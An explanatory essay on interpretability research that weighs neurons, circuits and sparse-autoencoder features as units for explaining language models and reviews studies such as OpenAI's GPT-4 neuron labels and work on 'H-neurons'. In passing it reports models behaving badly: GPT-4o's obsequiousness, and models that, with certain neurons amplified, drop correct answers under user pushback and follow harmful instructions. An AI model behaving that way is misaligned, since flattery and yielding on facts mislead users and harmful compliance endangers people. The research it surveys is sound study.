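A hash table stores items so that the computer can find them without searching through them all. A formula turns each item's name into a number, and the number determines where the item goes. If the formula gives 4,817 for "Ada" and the table has 100 places, Ada's telephone number might go in place 17, the remainder after dividing by 100. To look it up, the computer repeats the calculation and goes straight there.

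A hash table takes a paragraph to explain but would be very hard to discover from the computer's memory. The table may occupy a different region every time the program runs. Some programming languages also change the formula between runs, so the same data can leave different patterns. An expert might recognise a hash table from these traces, but someone who lacks the idea wouldn't know what to look for. Benson-Tilsen then imagines an alien computer whose program relies on an idea no human has had, and he thinks people who study minds are in much the same position.

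His argument has roughly these steps:

1. What people most need to understand about minds, such as what determines their values, involves concepts that nobody has yet.
2. Neural activity reflects these things only in a garbled form, as the memory reflects the hash table.
3. If researchers keep only the ideas that soon improve their predictions of the recordings, they will discard early versions of the right idea.
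4. There is another way to reach the missing concepts. People who try to make computers useful are likely to invent hash tables at some point, even if they never see the mysterious machine.
5. It is therefore more promising to study thinking itself, including one's own, and to build a theory of it than to read the structure of minds from neural data.

He made the same point with a calculator, which he thought was better explained by arithmetic than by transistors. Someone could simulate its physics well enough to predict every answer without understanding addition. He accepted that transistors are the right level for questions about transistors, or about how the machine carries out arithmetic. That exception could be large. Some calculators give 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3, when the correct answer is 1, because they keep a limited number of digits. People who worry about the safety of a model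 are often interested in this kind of departure from what it should do.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another alignment researcher, thought the verdict was too sweeping. He agreed that the level of abstraction was a crucial concern, but said that people in mechanistic interpretability and neuroscience understood the problem well, that many were trying to solve it, and that blanket dismissals would not help them. He also asked what Benson-Tilsen's theory would look like and what it would lead to in practice, such as a training technique, a design principle or a piece of mathematics.

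Benson-Tilsen replied that he could know an approach would fail without knowing what would succeed. He doubted that most people in the field understood the problem, judging from his conversations with them and the research they chose. He also denied wanting to outlaw their work.

His reply is logically fair, but the dialogue claims that studying thought directly is the more hopeful path, and to judge that, we need to know something about the prospects of both paths. Benson-Tilsen noted that the study of experience by introspection had achieved little in the past century, partly, he thought, because it was not scientific enough. Gietelink Oldenziel's question about practical results was therefore reasonable.

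Another participant asked which level is right for explaining why children look like their parents: noses and eyebrows, genes and molecules, or the relation between the two. Benson-Tilsen thought it was important both to discover the role of genes and to work out the molecular machinery. But for minds, he was looking for structures that are small enough for people to understand and design, and that determine a mind's effects in the terms people use to think about them. He saw a closer parallel in research on how an organism's organs and features develop. On this account, the two levels answer different questions.

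The task in the memory analogy is harder than the one interpretability researchers face, because the person in the story cannot type anything into the computer or look at its screen. Benson-Tilsen called this an artificial restriction and agreed that anyone who could use the computer normally should do so. Researchers can use a language model normally, and they can also change its activations and see how the text it produces changes.

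The model's internal patterns are also more stable than those of a hash table. The model's weights are the same in every run, so a direction that separates true statements from false ones in one set of texts can be tested on another. This weakens the second step of the argument, at least for concepts that people already have. It weakens the first step much less, because probing needs labelled examples and people can't label examples of a concept they haven't thought of.

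### Brain scans

The most familiar comparison is with brain scans. A functional scan tracks changes in blood oxygen, which show roughly where the brain is more active during a task. Each point in the image averages the activity of a great many neurons. A scan may show that a region becomes active when people read, but it seldom shows what the region computes. People who make this comparison suggest that reading a model's neurons tells us just as little about its reasoning.

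A brain scan has too little detail, whereas critics of neuron-level work usually complain that it has too much. A map of a model's regions would match a scan more closely, even if language models prove to have specialised regions like those of the brain. Ngo treated the coarse maps of neuroscience as an example to follow. Someone who thinks that scans explain very little about the mind should therefore expect little from a modular map, too. Neuron recordings and scans can both show activity accompanying a task without showing how the activity produces the result.

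As some of Ngo's readers pointed out, AI researchers also have far better access to their subject, down to every weight. The first advantage listed in Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) is that they can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, while neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons. AI researchers can also rerun a prompt with one activation changed and attribute any difference in the model's predictions to that change, whereas neuroscientists cannot return a brain to an earlier state.

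The microchip example shows that this access isn't enough. Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring and a record of every transistor, and they could repeat runs exactly and disable any part. Their analyses still did not recover how the chip works. They concluded that neuroscience would not solve its problems just by collecting more data with the same methods.

Benster describes an experiment on zebrafish larvae, which swim to hold their position when moving stripes beneath them simulate a current. The researchers recorded nearly every neuron, found groups that were active during swimming, and destroyed some of them with a laser. The effects varied widely. Some were as expected, but the fish swam more often after losing one area thought to be important for swimming. The recording had shown which neurons were active during the behaviour, but the researchers had to intervene to find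 out what those neurons contributed.

More powerful analysis can introduce its own errors. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German examining someone who does not. By combining the brain's responses to particular letters, the mind-reader could construct a pattern that appears whenever the person sees a German verb, even though only the mind-reader knows which words are German verbs. A sophisticated probe can produce false positives in the same way, so Goedecke would trust a pattern only if strengthening or weakening it changes what the model does. The change also has to be the expected one, and it wasn't when Galeone and colleagues steered Gemma 2-2B with their detector of invented places.

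Goedecke also defends describing models in everyday psychological terms. People could tell that OpenAI's GPT-4o was more obsequious than its o3 model without knowing which patterns of neurons corresponded to this, just as they judge one another's characters without brain scans. Such descriptions are useful, but they summarise what a model has already done, so Filan's reason for looking inside still applies.

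Whether interpretability mainly needs data or theory is harder to settle. One AI safety researcher reported that the neuroscientists he had spoken to expected more from a scanner that could measure individual neurons than from any theoretical breakthrough. Interpretability already has the equivalent of that scanner, so on this view its prospects are good. Someone with a graduate education in neuroscience argued instead that a hundred years of increasingly detailed recording had left the field with little understanding of the brain, because without a theory researchers don't know which facts matter. The huge literature on the structure of the human cortex, for example, did not help this person find out whether the cortex uses the same algorithm throughout. A study might show that one type of neuron is denser at the front than in the visual areas, but nobody could tell whether that affected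 the computation.

The two also disagreed about the discovery of DNA's structure. The first presented it as a triumph of experiment, since X-ray images of crystals had revealed what theorists could not work out. The second replied that a theoretical idea had guided the search. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had argued that the hereditary material must be an aperiodic crystal, stable enough to last but varied enough to carry information. The first researcher accepted that theory can help experimenters decide where to look, especially when a field is young, but thought that experiment and engineering matter more once it matures. He was unsure how mature AI was. People are still confused about basic concepts such as agency, which suggests the field is young, yet engineers have built very capable systems with little help from theory of this kind.

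## The single neuron as a unit of explanation

A neuron is the most convenient unit to study because the network's design already defines it and researchers can examine neurons one at a time. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers did this by hand in 2015 and 2016 with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time. Those researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation and line length, although nobody had explicitly trained the networks to track them.

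Results like these suggest that each neuron has a job and that a list of the jobs would explain the network. This view combines three separate claims. The first is that a neuron has a single meaning. The second is that a neuron is a usable node in a causal graph, so that researchers can keep it or switch it off and measure the effect on a behaviour. The third is that a list of neurons explains the behaviour to someone who reads it. A neuron may be a usable node even if it has four meanings, and readers may be unable to understand a list of neurons even if every neuron on it is a usable node.

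### Five features in two neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Some neurons in InceptionV1, for example, respond to both dogs and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

A small example shows how this works and when it fails. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to store five features. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The two columns after the angle give each feature's weights on the two neurons.

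| Feature | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout with feature 1 on | Readout with features 1 and 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The neurons in this example can have negative activations, as can those in most current language models. These models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be positive or negative.

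To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the feature's weight on that neuron and adds the results. With only feature 1 on, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Features 2 and 5 seem to be slightly on because their directions overlap with feature 1's. The next layer can remove this interference by subtracting 0.31 from every readout and replacing negative results with zero, which leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. The same procedure works for the other four features, so two neurons can store all five.

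When features 1 and 3 are both on, the activations add up to a point closest to the direction of feature 2. The same procedure now leaves only feature 2, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. When neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 are on, both have a readout of 1.31 and the other readouts are negative. Of the ten possible pairs, the procedure correctly identifies the five neighbouring pairs and gives a false report for the other five.

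The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely on together. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are on at once for about one input in a thousand. If each is on for 20% of inputs, this happens more than a quarter of the time. Methods that try to recover such features from a real model depend on the same condition, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes as a hope.

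Neuron 1 responds positively to three of the five features, strongly to feature 1 and weakly to features 2 and 5, so someone who studied it alone might reasonably call it polysemantic. An activation of 0.31 could mean that either feature 2 or feature 5 is on. The sign of neuron 2 shows which, so the layer carries information that neuron 1 alone lacks.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, though. Suppose the same two neurons store only two features, at 45 degrees and −45 degrees. The directions are perpendicular, but neuron 1 still responds to both features because neither lines up with a neuron. The network has a dimension for each feature, and the researcher could separate the two features by measuring along their directions instead of along individual neurons.

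### Labels written by GPT-4

If each neuron had a single meaning, we should be able to describe it. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, five containing its strongest activations and five chosen at random. The researchers scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,700 descriptions, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8.

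Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these top-scoring descriptions. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the examples that fitted its description, and only half of the examples that activated it fitted the description. GPT-4's scores did not help pick out the better descriptions, even within this group.

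A bad description can score well because the score depends on so few passages. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the error would lower the score only if one of the five random passages contained "2001".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect what the model does. If some neurons represent the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then replacing their activations with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks of this kind, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though neurons for numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the concept worked much better on every task, but it took hundreds of them to produce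 most of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both the model and the labelling method are old. The test was also strict in counting any activation above zero. A neuron might have a clear meaning when strongly active and a muddled one when barely active, and a description based on its strongest activations would then fail. But the results show that a convincing description of a neuron can be wrong about when the neuron activates, and that even an accurate description may not tell us what the neuron does.

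### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

The strongest case for neurons as the unit of explanation doesn't require them to have clear meanings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. Their main tests used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

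They took their sentences from an existing benchmark with four templates. In the simplest, "The parents" should be followed by "are" and "The parent" by "is". A harder template puts another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". For each template, they chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, each with one singular and one plural subject, and tested the choice on another 40 pairs.

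The measure of behaviour, m, is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a set of neurons C, the researchers fix every neuron outside it at its average activation and see how much of m is left. Then they do the reverse, fixing the neurons in C and leaving the others alone. If M is the full model, M∖C is the model without C, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed, the two results are

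Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model prefers the correct verb by 5 points, and by 1 point when every neuron is fixed. If the chosen neurons alone give 4.8 points, their faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. If the rest of the model gives 1.2 points without them, their completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is slightly misleading because a lower number is better.

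Both measures are necessary because a network can do the same job in more than one place. If it had two independent copies of the mechanism for agreement, either copy might score close to 1 on faithfulness. But removing one would leave the other working, and the poor completeness score would show that the researchers had missed the second copy.

The first improvement over earlier work came from changing what counts as a neuron. Previous comparisons had used the MLP's output, the numbers it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activations one step earlier, before the down-projection matrix W₂ mixes them. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller at the same quality. They suggest that the nonlinear step makes features more likely to line up with individual activations, but not with individual entries of the output. So earlier results that seemed to count against neurons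 had often tested the MLP's output instead.

The second improvement came from a better way to choose the neurons. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 at every token position, so researchers estimate each neuron's importance instead of ablating them one by one. The basic estimate is

importance of v ≈ Δv × ∂m/∂v

where Δv is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences of a pair, and ∂m/∂v is the slope, or how quickly m changes with the activation. But the slope may change along the way. The older method, integrated gradients, moves the activation gradually from one value to the other and averages the slope over several steps, ten in these experiments. This is slow, and the average can be noisy.

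Arora and colleagues switched to a method called RelP, which calculates the slope only once, in a simplified copy of the model. The copy treats the attention weights and several other quantities as constants for the input in question, so that most of the computation becomes linear. The gated neurons still need a correction. If a neuron is the product of a and b, and both depend on the input, the usual calculation credits the whole product to a and then again to b:

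a × ∂(ab)/∂a + b × ∂(ab)/∂b = 2ab

RelP therefore halves the credit. The researchers used the simplified copy only to rank the neurons, and measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model. With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, which was about as good as using features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the learned alternative to neurons. A neuron used at two token positions counts as two neurons.

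Ranking any large set of units by their estimated effect will turn up a few with large effects, even if the units are otherwise arbitrary. But the researchers ranked the entries of the MLP's output in the same way and needed far more of them. They also used different sentences for choosing and for testing, though all came from the same templates.

The results held up under several changes to the method. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons again without paired sentences, because people can't always write a suitable counterpart for the behaviour they want to study. They also tried setting the ablated neurons to zero instead of to their averages. In a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters, circuits built from activations before the down-projection were again about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs, and in one with nine billion they were also much smaller. In both models,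 the results were close to those from SAE features. However, the same team ran all of these tests.

The task is also narrow, because the model only chooses between two forms of one verb in sentences that follow fixed templates. The ablations affect only MLP neurons and leave the attention heads working, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism that brings the subject's number to the verb. Within these limits, the experiment is good evidence that neurons are usable nodes. The paper's circuit for questions about state capitals may also soften the conclusion of Huang and colleagues that single neurons have little effect, because scaling one neuron in that circuit usually changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

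### Clear when strong, mixed when weak

The claim that a neuron has one meaning has less support, but it isn't simply false. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoders, which are learned substitutes for an MLP block in which only a few features are active at a time. They counted each gated neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative, because the two signs respond to different directions in the input.

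They then used an automated test of how easily the texts that activate a unit can be told apart from other texts. Neurons did about as well as the transcoder's features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. A neuron's weaker activations tended to fall into several groups, each with a coherent theme.

The two-neuron example behaves much the same way. When only one feature is on, at full strength, an activation of 1 on neuron 1 can only come from feature 1, while an activation of 0.31 could come from feature 2 or feature 5. People who look only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, as interpretability researchers often do, will therefore tend to overestimate how clear the neuron is.

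Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, uses a mixture of neurons to translate the Russian word for "red". It activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and has no neuron there just for red. The transcoder does have features for red, which combine two to four neurons each. Common two-word phrases show the weakness of single neurons even more clearly. For each of 1,500 such phrases, the researchers picked the neuron that best detected it. These neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988, which is close to perfect, but that doesn't mean they represent the phrases. The text that activated such a neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, whereas the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder features contained it 75.6% of the time.

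Their results support neurons as nodes, but only with a learned correction and only when judged by the effect on the model's predictions. They kept only the most active neurons in a layer (around 50 works well, by their account), set the rest to zero and compared the model's predictions with the original ones. The neurons performed badly on this test. After the researchers trained one additional table of numbers to correct the layer's output, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with transcoders. The neurons still reproduced the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, which suggests that some of what a transcoder reproduces makes little difference to the model's predictions.

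How well a single neuron works as a unit also depends on the layer. Across 13 published transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many learned features that almost duplicate a single neuron. These make up about half of the features active at a given time in the later layers, but there are usually few in the early layers. A single neuron is therefore more likely to be a natural unit near the output. The transcoders were all for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. None of these models used the mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the network and is now common in the largest open models.

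### Neurons for hallucination and refusal

Agreement and translation are fairly easy to isolate, but if neurons are to be the unit for safety work, they must also help explain behaviours such as hallucination, in which a model gives a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it is hallucinating.

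They asked each model trivia questions ten times over and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was producing the answer itself, and trained a classifier on these contributions. The classifier minimises its errors plus a penalty,

λ (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … )

where each θ is the weight on one neuron and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons". In Llama 3.1 8B they make up 0.002% of the total, which is only about nine neurons.

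The method worked on six models. In Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right on 83.6% of new trivia answers, compared with 65.2% for one that used the same number of random neurons and 50% for guessing. The method also worked on biomedical questions and usually on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. But with Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was right on only 43.1% of the questions about invented things, worse than both guessing and random neurons (50.6%). In Mistral 7B, a classifier using random neurons was right on 80.9% of the answers about invented things, compared with 91.1% for the selected neurons, so much of the signal was not specific to the selected neurons.

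Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Stronger activations generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and misleading text, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, of which hallucination is one result. This finding is more interesting than the original one, but it also shows how little support the original name had. The new name may have the same problem, since all four tests measure some kind of compliance. As with the "Donkey Kong transistor", different tests might have suggested a different label. The effects also weren't always steady, and the researchers say that suppressing or amplifying the neurons alone is not enough for effective control.

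Later work casts more doubt on whether there is a fixed set of hallucination neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers in six domains (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code) on five models with three to eight billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 when classifiers were tested in the domain they were trained on, but fell to 0.563, not much better than chance, when they were tested in a different one.

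This result does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' success on biomedical questions, because the two studies tested different kinds of transfer. Answering biomedical questions still requires facts, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, but misjudging the tone of a news item is not the same as inventing a fact and would not necessarily involve the same neurons. Their results are good evidence against neurons that signal every kind of error, but weaker evidence against neurons that signal invented facts.

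The selection is also unstable, which is a more basic problem. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier with different random seeds, on average 47% of the neurons selected in either of two runs were selected in both. The penalty explains how this can happen. If two neurons carry exactly the same signal, putting a weight of 1 on either one, or half on each, gives the same predictions and the same penalty. If they are nearly identical, small chance variations in the data can decide which one the classifier keeps.

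*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that the classifier chooses from groups of correlated neurons, so a neuron on the list may only represent its group. A few neurons still appeared repeatedly. One in layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B appeared for both trivia and biomedical questions, and again in a comparison with a medical version of the model. The study proposes such neurons as targets for ablation and does not claim that they are a mechanism for hallucination. If the groups are real, they would be a better unit of explanation than any single member, even though a few members may be enough to detect hallucination.

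*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) studied the refusal of harmful requests at a coarser scale, transplanting groups of weights between models to see which ones carried the behaviour. In two model families, these were mostly the MLP weights, especially those in layers 8 to 11. The paper says that this shows where the relevant information is but not how the model uses it, and it leaves the examination of single neurons for later. A concentration in four layers is equally compatible with a handful of refusal neurons and with a pattern spread across tens of thousands of neurons.

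### What a list of neurons leaves out

A list of neurons may explain very little, even where neurons are clearly usable as the nodes of a circuit. Arora and colleagues looked up automatic descriptions for the neurons in a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". The descriptions come from a newer labelling method than the one Huang and colleagues tested. In the newer method, a language model writes 20 candidate descriptions of a neuron, and the method keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

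Some of the neurons make sense. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages and is important at the word "secretaries". At the last word before the verb, the important neurons are mostly in the final layers and relate more to the upcoming verb or pronoun. One of these responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. The combination is strange, but a neuron that distinguishes singular "it" could plausibly help the model choose "has" over "have".

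Many of the other descriptions are hard to connect with the task. One neuron that matters at "secretaries" is described as "the term 'Times' in various contexts". Another, which matters just before the verb, has one description about the word "than" in comparisons and another about pronouns. We can't tell from the list alone whether the descriptions are poor, whether the neurons have several meanings and the labelling method picked the wrong one for this sentence, or whether a neuron's contribution only makes sense in combination with those of the others.

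Addition is a clearer example of the last possibility. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe earlier work that traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18, some of which respond at regular intervals as the numbers increase. When they ablated the transcoder features that correspond to these neurons, addition accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. A neuron that responds at intervals of ten could help distinguish an answer of 17 from 18, but not from 27. The model needs other neurons for that, so an explanation of how it adds has to describe how the neurons combine.

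The connections are much harder to interpret than the neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons for agreement and tried to keep only the connections that matter, but they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of more than 80%. A graph of this size is too large for a person to follow by eye, although a computer can store and test it.

A list of neurons can identify the parts behind a behaviour without explaining it. Olah and colleagues set a useful standard for explanation with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which they understood well enough to set the weights by hand and get a similar result. Someone with only the list of 200 agreement neurons could not do this, and would have to run the model to find out how it handles a sentence with a different structure.

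Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better descriptions and principled ways of grouping the neurons. If that works, researchers could still test and edit individual neurons, but they would explain the model's behaviour in terms of the groups.

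## Learned features as a unit of explanation

Arora and colleagues called for a principled way to group neurons, and the method researchers have tried most is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction, so it can combine many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to many entries. Researchers usually call the entries "features", but a feature is supposed to be something the model itself represents. The main dispute about SAEs is whether the entries they learn match the model's own features.

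### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activations at one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. If x is this list of numbers, the SAE computes

z = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder, E, and the decoder, D, are tables of learned numbers, and a and b are learned offsets. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z contains one number for each dictionary entry, its strength on this input, and is usually many times longer than x. Each column of D is the direction of one entry. The SAE multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, its reconstruction of x.

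Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

over a large amount of text. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, where m is the number of entries and λ sets the price of using them. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of entries at once and nobody could read the result. Researchers also fix the length of each direction, usually at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could lower the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer, with no gain in sparsity.

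The penalty makes the SAE's strengths too small. Suppose x is exactly the direction of one entry, so that the correct strength is 1, and λ is 0.1. The loss for a strength of z is then (1 − z)² + 0.1z, which is lowest at z = 0.95. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero, commonly with k between 32 and 150.

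No SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly. Researchers often report the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average. Any explanation written in terms of the entries leaves out the remaining error, x − x̂, which may still affect the model's behaviour.

### From 512 neurons to 4,000 features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to solve the problem of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In 2023, Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic's researchers used an SAE to decompose that neuron's layer, which had 512 neurons, into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew and statements about nutrition. A human judge who did not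 know which were features and which were neurons rated the features much easier to interpret.

The researchers could also steer the model by activating an entry artificially. In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic strengthened an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model, and the resulting chatbot brought the bridge into almost all its answers. The label was therefore right about at least one effect of activating the entry.

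Anthropic concluded that features were better units of analysis than neurons, and that the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science. It also described the number of entries in the dictionary as a "knob" that adjusts the resolution, with more entries giving a finer view of the model. This is convenient for researchers, but it makes it harder to regard features as the model's natural units, because the number of natural units should not depend on a setting of the tool.

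### Are the entries natural units?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Earlier researchers had suggested that a large enough dictionary might have these properties. If one did, researchers would know which unit to use, at least for the layer the dictionary was trained on.

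Researchers already knew that entries split as dictionaries grow. One small dictionary had an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger one had three in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting alone might be harmless, like replacing "dog" with a list of breeds. Leask and colleagues asked whether larger dictionaries only split the entries of smaller ones or also cover things the smaller ones miss.

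"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" used eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers inserted entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing information. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and the combined one includes it twice. There were too many combinations to test, so the researchers sorted most entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

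The smallest GPT-2 dictionary was incomplete. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". On text where this entry was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

To test whether entries can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and described each original direction with about four of them. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into pieces including scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. The researchers also gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's pieces and asked it to pick the entry from five options. It was right 73% of the time, while guessing would be right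 20% of the time.

This is good evidence that many entries share parts, but weaker evidence that they are nothing more than those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the remainder. We also have no more reason to think the meta-SAE's pieces are atomic than to think the original entries are, since both come from the same kind of tool. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task.

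### What the sparsity penalty rewards

The sparsity penalty helps explain why training doesn't produce one natural set of entries. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, covers every combination but needs two active entries for a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each coloured shape, needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it adds no information and hides that the model represents colour and shape separately.

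Absorption is a related problem. An entry might seem to detect words that start with S but fail to activate on "short", because a separate entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Activating one entry instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, but it leaves the "starts with S" entry with arbitrary exceptions. Researchers can look for these exceptions by comparing the entry with a probe trained to detect the same property.

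An SAE can identify the wrong features even when its dictionary is correct. In the earlier example of five features stored in two neurons, turning on features 1 and 3 together gives the activations 0.19 and 0.59, which equal 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. An SAE with all five correct directions could reconstruct these activations perfectly with features 1 and 3, at a penalty of 2λ, or with feature 2 alone, at a penalty of 0.62λ. The second reconstruction has the lower loss, even though feature 2 is not active.

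It is hard to measure how often this matters in a real model, because nobody has a list of the model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each reached an explained variance of 0.71. Yet three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and almost all of those were among the most common. The fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common, so the problem was solvable in principle.

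Random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in the 2,304 of a small language model, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.1 instead of 0.02, which makes the artificial problem harder in one respect. But real features are probably not spread out at random, and related ones may overlap much more. The experiment does show that a wrong dictionary can still give a good reconstruction.

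Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, comparing ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. The restricted versions scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a few dictionary entries (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). But they could still learn a good deal. In one version, each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting direction fell to 0.8. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction starts nearly perpendicular to any given feature, but this much movement can bring its similarity with the feature to about 0.6. The results therefore show that the usual scores barely distinguish a fully trained dictionary from a badly handicapped one, not that trained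 SAEs learn nothing.

Another reason for doubt is that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their entries, according to Barez and colleagues. Common entries with clear meanings tend to return, while rare ones vary. Broad groups of related entries are more consistent than individual entries.

Average scores can also hide the worst entries. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the entries that contribute most to total activation are less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 entries, the ten most frequently active entries typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. A score that counts every entry equally gives these ten almost no weight, even though they would appear in a large share of explanations.

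### Detection and discovery
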